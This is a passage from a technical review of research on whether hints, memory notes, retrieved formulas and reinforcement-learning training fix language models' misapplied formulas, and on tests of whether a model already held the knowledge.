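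*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a successor to Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE stores notes as separate entries, counts how often each one helped or misled the model, and edits single entries instead of rewriting the whole text. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, notes made from training questions with known answers raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on new questions from 67.5% to 85.5%. When the model took notes during the test without access to the correct answers, it scored 78.5% with ACE and 62.5% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, compared with 67.5% without notes.

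ACE also lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labelling figures in financial reports, when its notes were made without correct answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the notes when there is no reliable way to tell which answers were right. The training and test questions for Formula came from the same benchmark, so the 18-point gain may show transfer only to similar questions.

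### Harm to answers that were right before

The clearest evidence that written lessons can make a model's answers worse comes from problems it could already solve. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without notes. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule for transforming a grid of coloured squares. GPT-5.4 then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles and revised the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19.

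When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes, so it is unlikely that it had solved them only by luck before. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds. The paper reports that 40% of the 33 went unsolved in all ten runs with notes, compared with none without notes, but the zero is probably a result of how the researchers chose the puzzles.

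One cause they identify is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In simulated household tasks, overly general lessons misled a model when two tasks differed only in whether it had to clean an object before putting it down. "Use the harmonic mean for speeds" is also too general, because it omits the condition "over equal distances".

Keeping the original solutions avoided much of the damage. On the grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with the unedited solutions and 43.2% with lessons it kept rewriting. For the car problem, this would mean storing the whole worked round trip, which still shows the equal distances.

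Stored procedures can do the most harm when a new task looks similar but has the opposite goal. In *STRATA* (2026), an agent with a memory system called Hermes retrieved such a procedure in a simulated science task, followed it exactly and scored −100. An agent without memory solved the same task. In the paper, linking a procedure to a warning about its opposite raised the average score on the simulated science tasks from 78.7 to as much as 96.7, though success still depends on the model following the warning.

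Another remedy is to turn the part that changes into an input. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the controls reverse from one level to the next. In all three runs, Anthropic's Opus 5 kept using the old direction on the fifth level and failed. In two runs, it then rewrote its script so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and it found the right one within a few actions on the next level. In the third run, it only replaced the old direction with the new one, and it failed again when the controls switched back. Replacing "plain average" with "harmonic mean" likewise swaps one fixed choice for another, whereas "total distance over total time" makes the times an input.

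Some methods try to control how widely a fix applies. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate notes for different kinds of task and makes a rule general only after it has worked in several of them. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes a prompt only if the flaw can be stated as a general principle. For example, if a comment says that one solution wrongly kept x = 2 after squaring, the method turns it into a check to make after any similar step. *RIZZ*'s approach is safer for the harmonic mean rule, which sounds general but fails when a trip spends equal time at each speed.

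### Hints written for each problem

A hint written for one problem doesn't have to carry over to others, but each new problem then needs its own hint. In *HintMR*, GPT-5.2 wrote step-by-step hints after seeing the solution or the final answer, and people checked them. With about 12 such hints per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 20 of 29 AIME problems from 2024, up from six. The hints came from the solutions, so they supplied much of the method.

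The more useful test for transfer is whether a small model can learn to write hints without seeing the solution. *HintMR* trained one on hints for 101 olympiad-style problems, and with its help the same solver solved ten of 29 problems. On 75 new olympiad-style problems, the trained model's hints raised the score of another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 35 to 44. Hints from an untrained small model lowered it to 27, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B got at least eight problems wrong that it had solved alone. Some of these failures may be due to chance.

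In the paper's eight runs on the 15 AIME problems from 2025, the trained hint writer, used as a solver, averaged 9.2% without hints and zero with them. This contradicts the paper's claim that the trained hints never lowered scores on those problems.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, asked small models to write hints for their own mistakes. Each model saw its wrong solution and the correct answer, wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and tried the problem again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The researchers also tried telling a model only that its answer was wrong, which gives away the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and asking again. This raised accuracy by 2.45 points, although they tested it on fewer combinations of model and task.

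Models retried only the problems they had got wrong, so scores could not fall even if the same hints would have harmed correct answers. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan report that many of them were repetitive, too general or illogical, so the models often could not explain their mistakes even when they had the right answer.

### Feedback from a formula sheet

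A formula collection falls between a reusable prompt and a new hint for each problem, because the collection stays the same but a search picks which parts to show. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, used one in two ways with four small models. In the first, the search added three passages from the collection to each test question. In the second, the models received feedback during training but not during the test. To produce the feedback, GPT-4o found the first wrong step in a solution and classified it as a misreading, a conceptual error or a calculation error. For conceptual errors, such as using a law where it doesn't apply, the feedback included formulas from the collection.

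Both versions raised average accuracy across five physics benchmarks, by 4 to 9 points with formulas at test time and by 11 to 21 after training. Jaiswal and colleagues report conceptual errors as a share of wrong answers, and this share rose for two of the models. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives a rough estimate of how often conceptual errors occurred on their set of 370 problems.

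| Model | Unaided | Formulas added at test time | After training with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27% | 39% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 57% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 32% | 23% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 34% | 34% | 27% |

Retrieving formulas at test time reduced conceptual errors for the two Llama models, made no difference for Phi and increased them for Qwen, even though Qwen solved more problems overall. The collection searched in that version contained only formulas and constants, without worked examples or explanations. A search can therefore return a real formula with little to show whether it fits the problem, and the model can then misapply it. The paper likewise concludes that retrieving the right principle does not guarantee that a model will use it correctly.

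### One prompt for all of school mathematics

The most general fix is a single instruction for every class of problem. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vats, Min and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts with GPT-4o on 500 problems from each of 56 school mathematics topics. GPT-4o scored 28.8% with a structured prompt that gave detailed formatting rules and asked for only the final answer, and 39.0% with a step-by-step prompt.

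The effect of the step-by-step prompt varied widely by topic, which the average doesn't show. The prompt raised the score on algebra from 15.3% to 48.4% but lowered it on comparison tasks, such as putting numbers in order, from 50.4% to 17.9%. The score on probability was 3.6% with both prompts. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored zero on 13 topics, including deciding whether a number is prime.

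Vats and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning interferes with some kinds of task. Errors in marking the answers seem a more likely explanation, since random guessing on a true-or-false question should be right about half the time. In a smaller experiment by the same group, GPT-4o scored 76% on a harder sorting task when it could reason and 28% when it could not. The structured prompt's formatting rules also lowered accuracy on multiplication and division, from 74% with a simple prompt to 7% with the full set of rules. A prompt can change scores this much without containing any mathematics, so any test of a formula hint needs a control with the same formatting.

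### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests a correction for one misapplied formula on a range of problems, from the same problem with new numbers to unrelated ones. LEAP and the note-taking methods add many pieces of advice at once and report averages over mixed questions. The hint studies use new text for each problem, and the formula searches select different passages each time. It is therefore hard to trace a gain or loss in any of them to a single rule.

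The car problem would be enough for a first test. A researcher could give a model the harmonic mean rule, the same rule with its equal-distance condition, or the principle that average speed is total distance divided by total time. The questions would include round trips, equal-time trips that the model already gets right, trips with unequal legs, and fuel use in both kinds of unit.

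## Training experiments: making the fix work without the hint

A hint helps only when it is in the prompt. Training can try to make the correction permanent by adjusting the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, until the model answers 48 without the hint. If feedback on right and wrong answers is enough, the model probably already had the method, but if the training has to supply the formula, it is less clear what the model had before.

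### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a round of training goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
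3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts at the car problem gives the correct answer, 48, and the others give 50. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875/0.354 = 2.47 and each wrong one has −0.35. The training makes a solution more likely only after the model has written it, since nobody shows the model the harmonic mean.

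If all eight attempts give 50, every reward equals the average. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right. A model that succeeds with probability p produces a mixed group with probability

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8,

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that all eight fail and that all eight succeed. At p = 20% this is 83%. At p = 0.2% it is 1.6%, so only about one group in 63 teaches the model anything. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out an indirect way forward, since training on other problems changes the same parameters and may bring a hopeless problem within reach.

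### What the reward repaired

Ran and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on problems from 70 of their physical mechanisms without stating the formulas. They counted a mechanism as learned if the trained model solved at least half of its outside problems with new numbers.

Before training, the researchers drew 1,280 answers for each mechanism, 64 to each of 20 outside problems. Qwen3-8B gave no correct answer for 14 mechanisms. Thirteen of these stayed unlearned in both training runs and with every reward the researchers tried, and the other reached 50% in only one run. Across 69 mechanisms, pass@64 before training predicted which ones training would repair with an AUC of 0.91 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.97), meaning a randomly chosen repaired mechanism had a higher pass@64 than a randomly chosen unrepaired one about 91% of the time.

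The share of mechanisms that Qwen3-8B learned rose steeply with its initial success rate:

| Success per attempt before training | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Under 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5 to 2% | 4 to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2 to 10% | 15 to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| Over 10% | Mostly over 57% | 10 of 10 |

More training did not help on the mechanisms where success was rarest. Ran and colleagues continued one Qwen3-8B run for 200 steps on eight mechanisms the model had not learned, sampling each problem about ten times as often as before. It still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, it produced no rewarded answer in roughly 8,500 attempts at the outside problems, so training still had nothing to reinforce.

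Qwen3.5-9B fits the pattern less well, because it learned two of the five mechanisms it had never solved, including the logarithmic rule for carbon dioxide. It may have been able to find that rule occasionally before training, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 28% chance of failing 1,280 times in a row. Training on the other mechanisms may also have made the first success possible.

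Average scores hide these differences between mechanisms. On the 46 benchmark traps, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.8% to 54.9% (43.5 to 66.3), about level with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash when neither used thinking. But on mechanisms left out of training, Qwen3-8B's outside accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 points, so training on some formulas evidently gave the model little help with others.

The gains seem to come from the reward itself. In a separate experiment, Ran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 190 textbook problems, and its accuracy on new problems of the same kind rose by 23.8 points. When they replaced the reward with a coin toss, its scores on nine test sets changed by −3.9 to +3.0 points.

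### The same pattern in medical calculations

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) found a similar limit in medicine in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the clinical calculations in MedCalc-Bench, in some runs with rewards alone and in others after a warm-up on about 2,000 worked examples.

| Type of calculation | Untrained | Rewards only | Examples only | Examples, then rewards |
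|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 15.8% | 86.3% | 49.2% | 81.3% |
| Laboratory values | 8.9% | 38.8% | 30.9% | 55.7% |
| Dates | 1.7% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Diagnosis | 8.3% | 35.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Risk | 7.9% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| Severity | 8.8% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Dosage conversion | 7.5% | 7.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| All questions | 9.7% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

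Dosage conversion shows the limit of rewards alone most clearly. In one question, the model must convert a dose of oral cortisone to the equivalent dose of intravenous prednisolone, which requires knowing the drugs' relative strengths. Before training, the model's pass@12 on such questions was 3.4%, and rewards alone did not change its accuracy. The worked examples raised accuracy to 75%. Across the seven types, pass@12 before training accounted for 91% of the variation in how much rewards alone helped, though seven data points are few for such an estimate.

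Lin and colleagues distinguish misapplied knowledge, which rewards can correct, from missing knowledge, which examples have to supply. This distinction helps in deciding how to train, but a low pass@12 doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. The model could have seen the drug equivalences before and almost never retrieved them. Lin and colleagues also found that training on examples produced strong gains on formulas that appeared in the training data but much weaker results on those that didn't, particularly for risk and severity scores.

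### Supplying the formula during training

The medical examples went to every type of calculation, so their effect can't be separated cleanly from differences in difficulty. Ran and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the number of worked examples for each mechanism in each run. They chose 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B rarely solved and that training with rewards alone had failed to fix in two runs. The model received zero, one, two or four examples of each mechanism before the usual reinforcement learning.

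Qwen3-8B wrote the training examples itself. The researchers gave it the correct formula as a hint in the prompt, kept a program that solved both the inside and the outside version, and then paired that program with the original problems, without the hint.

Examples raised final accuracy on outside problems by 61.3 points (interval 38.5 to 82.9). The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without. Most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed the warm-up. With one example, accuracy rose from 3.3% after the warm-up to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. With four, it rose from 50.6% to 87.5%. A single example apparently made correct attempts just common enough for the rewards to reinforce them.

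A replication with another model, Ministral 3 8B, was inconclusive. Examples added 50.0 points, but the interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4. Only three of the 12 mechanisms served as controls without examples, and the model learned one of them anyway. A general warm-up on the model's own solutions to other problems had already raised its success rate on that mechanism from zero to between 0.2 and 1.1%.

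The other successful method used two copies of Qwen3-8B. The teacher, a frozen copy, had the correct formula in its prompt, while the student, the copy being trained, had only the problem. The student wrote programs, and at each token, training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's. Ran and colleagues tested this on seven mechanisms that the model had never solved unaided but often solved when the prompt stated the formula. Accuracy on the outside problems rose from 0 to 70.7% (40.0 to 95.4) over two runs, and the student learned the same five mechanisms each time.

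Accuracy stayed at zero whether the teacher received a formula from a different mechanism or no formula. The wrong formula therefore didn't help, though it didn't necessarily do harm. This shows that the content of the right formula mattered, not just the presence of a teacher. The comparisons used seven mechanisms and one run for each control.

When a hint works, that is a good sign that a model can learn from a teacher, a copy of itself that has the hint, but it is little evidence of whether rewards alone could replace the hint. Over 65 mechanisms, the student's unaided pass@64 predicted repair by rewards with an AUC of 0.89, while the teacher's accuracy with the formula did no better than chance (0.51). For repair by the teacher, the teacher's accuracy was the better predictor, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.62 for pass@64.

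Ran and colleagues also put the formula into the training data as a plain sentence, in four question-and-answer pairs per mechanism. This had no clear effect on accuracy, which changed by 6.5 points (−9.0 to 20.0) across the 17 mechanisms. When asked the same questions after the warm-up, the models never reproduced the sentence exactly, so they may not have absorbed it at all. Much more repetition might work better. By contrast, putting the same sentence in the prompt immediately recovers most of the lost accuracy.

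### Better answers, worse judgement

The trained models got better at outside problems without losing much accuracy on inside ones. In the 166 cases where Ran and colleagues found that some form of training had repaired a mechanism, inside accuracy never fell by more than 10 points. But rewarding correct answers made the models worse at saying when the standard formula applies. Ran and colleagues measured this ability as the share of outside problems for which a model calls the standard formula invalid, minus the share of inside problems for which it does so. On the mechanisms the models had learned, this difference fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B (0.3 to 19.5) and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B (4.2 to 27.3).

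A model that always uses the logarithmic rule gets both versions right without making that judgement, so rewarding only the answer does nothing to preserve it. Also rewarding correct judgements raised the measure by 25.3 points for Qwen3-8B (interval 15.8 to 35.6) and 54.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B (interval 44.3 to 65.4) compared with rewarding answers alone, even on mechanisms left out of training.

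After training with answer rewards, a larger share of the remaining errors matched the standard formula's value. The share rose from 31% by 20.4 points (11.3 to 30.3) for wrong outside answers on mechanisms left out of training. The models may have become more reliable at calculating with the standard formula, including where it was the wrong one. But the remaining errors came from a different mix of mechanisms than before, so Ran and colleagues don't conclude that individual errors became worse or harder to detect.

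### Does this training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most cited case that reinforcement learning doesn't give models new reasoning ability, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, but also makes them lose some of those solutions. Distillation, in their case training on solutions written by a stronger model, raised scores at every number of attempts.

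The ProRL paper (2025) argues that much longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, particularly in areas where it started out weak. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting and trained models both solved everything. On three other puzzle tasks, the first version kept its lead over the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. So training can expand what a model solves, but in these tests gains were less common than losses.

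The losses may be a side effect of training and a poor measure of what the model gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem solved once in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise the figure, but it can concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution. In their experiment, 15 further passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

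That result is consistent with the rule that a model learns nothing from a group of failed attempts. The rule holds for GRPO and similar methods, but a different reward can avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1, apparently without subtracting the group's average, so the model still becomes less likely to repeat failed attempts.

Researchers have also tried to settle the question with small models whose whole training they control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found real gains, up to 42% in pass@128, when the problems were slightly harder than those the model had already learned. The gains vanished when the problems were familiar or far too hard. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills if the model had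 the separate skills first, and its lead persisted at 512 attempts. But in a case reported in *Select and Improve* (2026), the separate skills were not enough, and the model learned to chain three to five calculations only if its earlier training had included chains of two.

For the car problem, the separate skills would be working out a time from a distance and a speed, adding times, and dividing one total by another. A model with all of these might learn to combine them from rewards, even if it had never seen the harmonic mean. But no combination of general skills produces a conversion factor between two drugs. Much of the disagreement probably comes from averaging results across these two kinds of problem.

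### What many attempts can settle

If a model solves a problem in one of k attempts with valid working, it can produce the method. Failure is less informative, because after n failures in a row we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.23% for 1,280. That limit never reaches zero, however many attempts fail. Yue and colleagues also note that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Pass@k therefore measures how rare a solution is, and researchers still have to decide how rare it can be before they stop counting it as evidence of capability.

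Whether an improvement counts as capability or elicitation can depend on k, the number of attempts the untrained model is given. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) classified each problem a model learned to solve as self-distillation if the untrained model had solved it within 16 attempts, and as capability gain if it hadn't. Self-distillation accounted for most of the progress in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the untrained models must have been able to solve some of the problems counted as capability gain.

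Lucky answers cause the opposite error. When Ran and colleagues reran rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest school word problems their models had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain their main result on these problems.

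In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a trained model led its starting model by only 2.4 points (−0.8 to 5.6) at 256 attempts when just the final answer counted. The gap was much larger on 50 hard problems where a second model also checked the reasoning. The trained model solved 52% of these within 192 attempts, and the starting model solved 10%. However, the starting model reached 50% when the researchers let it think at length before answering, so most of the trained model's advantage on these problems came from elicitation rather than new ability.

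### Training with hints, then taking them away

If a model never solves a problem alone, a hint can help it reach a first correct answer, which training can then reward. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the first half of a worked solution in front of each hard problem, trained until progress stopped, and then cut the hint to the first quarter of the solution. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's score without hints rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 49.5% to 62.3% on the 2025 AIME.

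Their explanation is that a hint makes a rare success more likely by supplying part of the solution. If a solution has two halves and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts, it gets the whole solution right once in 10,000. Given the first half, it succeeds about once in 100. But the formal argument assumes that the model has a reasonable probability of writing the hint itself. That assumption suits a competition problem in which every step is familiar, but it may not hold for a formula that the model never produces.

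In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang and colleagues give the model hints only after every unaided attempt at a problem has failed. The hints come in three tiers, from a concept to a calculation step. The successful hinted attempt then replaces one of the failed ones, so the group again contains both successes and failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% across seven mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 45.2% with ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the tier with concepts and formulas lowered the average to 49.2%, and leaving out the calculation steps lowered it to 48.0%. These two drops are small, given that two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, with one attempt per problem.

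Nath and colleagues also give hints only after the model fails completely, using hints that GPT-4o wrote from reference solutions. *Scaf-GRPO* makes the successful solution more likely when the hint is present and relies on the improvement carrying over to the plain problem. Nath and colleagues instead make the solution more likely for the plain problem itself, as Ran and colleagues did with their worked examples. This is closer to the aim of removing the hint, but Nath and colleagues reported a smaller gain, from 49.3% with ordinary GRPO to 51.0%.

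Giving too many hints during training largely cancels the benefit. When Nath and colleagues gave hints on every problem, the trained model scored 41.0% when tested without them, barely above the untrained model's 38.4%. Zhang and colleagues likewise got worse results when they offered hints from the start. A model that always trains with a hint gets little practice at noticing the same things without one.

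### What trainability says about a hint

A reward for a correct answer contains almost no information about physics. If a model learns the logarithmic rule from such rewards, it must have recalled the rule or put it together from what it already knew, so a hint that had the same effect was mostly eliciting existing knowledge. Tests that train only a very small number of parameters extend this argument, because so few parameters can add little new knowledge.

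Training on one worked example also takes little work, but the example supplies information. Qwen3-8B was given the formula when it wrote the example programs, so learning from them doesn't show that it already knew the formula. But the model wrote the rest of the solution itself, which shows that the formula was nearly all it lacked. This is a reason for someone who keeps adding the same hint to a prompt to train the model on it instead, provided the later problems resemble the training problems. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, every model trained on the template about the weight of water in a cloud learned it perfectly, but only one of 22 trained models and intermediate versions solved a textbook problem that needs the same correction.

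Failure to train a model to apply the fix without the hint is weaker evidence, because the training method may be at fault. Ordinary runs discarded groups with identical rewards and drew new ones. A nearly identical setup without that step learned only four of 33 mechanisms that the ordinary runs had repaired. If Ran and colleagues had used only that setup, they might have concluded that the other 29 were beyond the model's ability.

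Some hints are still needed after every training method tried so far. Qwen3-8B did not learn that methane's warming effect grows with the square root of its concentration, whether it was trained with rewards, on worked examples, or by a teacher with the formula. Until another training method works, a user who needs that calculation from such a model has to keep the formula in the prompt or run the calculation in a program that contains it.

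## Tests of whether the knowledge was already in the model

A correct answer after a hint that states the formula can't show that the model already knew it, because a model that never learned the formula can put in the numbers just as well. A cue that leaves the formula out is a better test. If such a cue produces a correct answer in 60% of models that know the formula and 5% of those that don't, a correct answer favours prior knowledge by a likelihood ratio of 12 to 1.

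*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes the same distinction for translation. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator fairly tests whether it can translate French words, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt does not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. A formula hint similarly supplies the formula.

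Rare success without a hint is also good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, if the working is valid. Internal signals might reveal information that the model's answers don't show. Cues and internal signals matter most for mechanisms like those Qwen3-8B never solved without the formula, because repeated attempts don't settle those cases.

### Giving only the start of the answer

People who can't quite recall a name often get it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open-weight models for a similar effect, using factual questions from trivia and web searches. They started each reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. The main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, since otherwise the cue would be the whole answer.

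On the English questions, the cue corrected 22 to 49% of errors, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors and made 5.5% of the previously right answers wrong. A random token in the same place lowered every model's accuracy, and a plausible wrong token lowered it for both Llama models tested with one. The benefit therefore depends on the cue being correct.

But even one token can give an answer away. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could reach the same answers with no cue. They had the Llama models reason step by step ("thinking") 16 times per question, and noted which of the questions originally missed the models answered correctly at least once.

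| Model | Original errors | Solved at least once by thinking | Cue's success on those | Cue's success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 | 59.3% | 59.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 | 47.2% | 61.0% | 33.8% |

The cue worked about twice as often on answers that the model could sometimes reach alone, as one would expect if it mainly helps with recall. But guessing could produce the same pattern, because a question with few plausible answers is easier both to get right in 16 attempts and to guess from a first letter. For Llama-3.1 8B, nearly a quarter of the errors that the cue fixed were on questions that the model had never answered correctly by thinking. Some of those fixes may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts that the model knew but didn't recall in 16 attempts.

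Sok and colleagues controlled for guessing more directly by pairing questions that have the same type of answer. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's, such as "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared pairs in which the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities. If the first token only narrowed the options, the model should be equally confident in its continuation of either one. Llama-3.1 8B was more confident after the correct token on 66.7% of 2,332 questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

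Choosing the more confident of the two continuations gave the right answer 25.3% of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 15%, because correct starts led to the right answer 30.1% of the time and wrong ones almost never did. The models' confidence evidently distinguishes some correct starts that they don't produce. However, their confidence was usually higher still for their own wrong start, so searching over possible first characters without using the correct answer gained little for Llama-3.1 8B.

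### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

The check with repeated thinking borrows from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to that fact, stopped just before the key detail, and had the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The model gave eight replies per task, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right.

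The test for whether the model knew a fact was stricter. Without the passage, it had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. The questions asked about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. For example, the model had to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, and also the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By these tests, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts directly, and 11 to 12% even with thinking. In models built for long reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, so recovery through thinking is a useful sign that a fact was encoded, but not proof.

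Sok and colleagues' test for encoded knowledge, at least one success in 16 attempts with thinking, is looser than the Calderon and colleagues criterion they attribute it to. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without thinking, because a model can also reach an answer by inference or an educated guess. A single lucky guess in 16 attempts is also enough to pass. The 59.9% and 26.6% are therefore for errors where the model can and can't reach the right answer by reasoning, which correspond only roughly to stored and missing facts.

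Rare facts were much harder for the models to recall than popular ones, even when the models had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. If formulas behave the same way, the relatively uncommon ones in Ran and colleagues' experiment are those one would expect a model to have stored but fail to recall.

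### From facts to formulas

That step is an inference, because both studies used short factual answers. A solver can derive the harmonic mean from the definition of speed, but can't derive the name of a club. A model may also recall a formula without recalling when it applies.

The closest existing test on formulas is the recall-first prompt, which contained no physics but raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on outside problems by 11 points. Researchers could adapt the sharper designs to formulas. For carbon dioxide, they could show the model a textbook passage that stops just before the logarithmic rule. For the car problem, they could begin the model's solution with either "average speed = 2 ×", the start of the harmonic-mean formula, or "average speed = √", the start of the geometric-mean formula, and compare the model's confidence after each.

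A model that completes the first of these openings as 2·v1·v2/(v1 + v2) has supplied most of the formula itself. Giving it the same opening for the equal-times trip would test whether it also applies the formula only where it is correct.

### Signals inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Sok and colleagues cite several studies in which probes recovered the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong.

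A probe that finds nothing is inconclusive. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes at each layer of three models to predict, before the model answered, the correct option in multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, logic and mathematics. They compared each probe with always choosing the most common option, and note that a probe that does no better doesn't show that the information is absent, only that this simple probe can't reliably read it for that prompt and at that point in the text.

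A successful probe can also mislead. On the car problem, a probe might learn to separate outside problems from inside ones by detecting the phrase "the same road". This would show that the model represents that phrase, but not that it has learned the harmonic mean. A more convincing probe would distinguish the right formula from wrong ones in problems whose wording doesn't reveal which formula is right.

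Calderon and colleagues avoided internal signals partly because the companies behind frontier models don't give access to them. They also consider it an open question how reliably methods that use these signals show what a model has stored.

### Stating a rule and failing to use it

The simplest way to test whether a model already knows a formula is to ask for it, as with GPT-4 and focal distance. The question has to be neutral, since asking for "the harmonic mean of two speeds" already names the method.

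A model may be able to state a rule but not use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

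The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" measures how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

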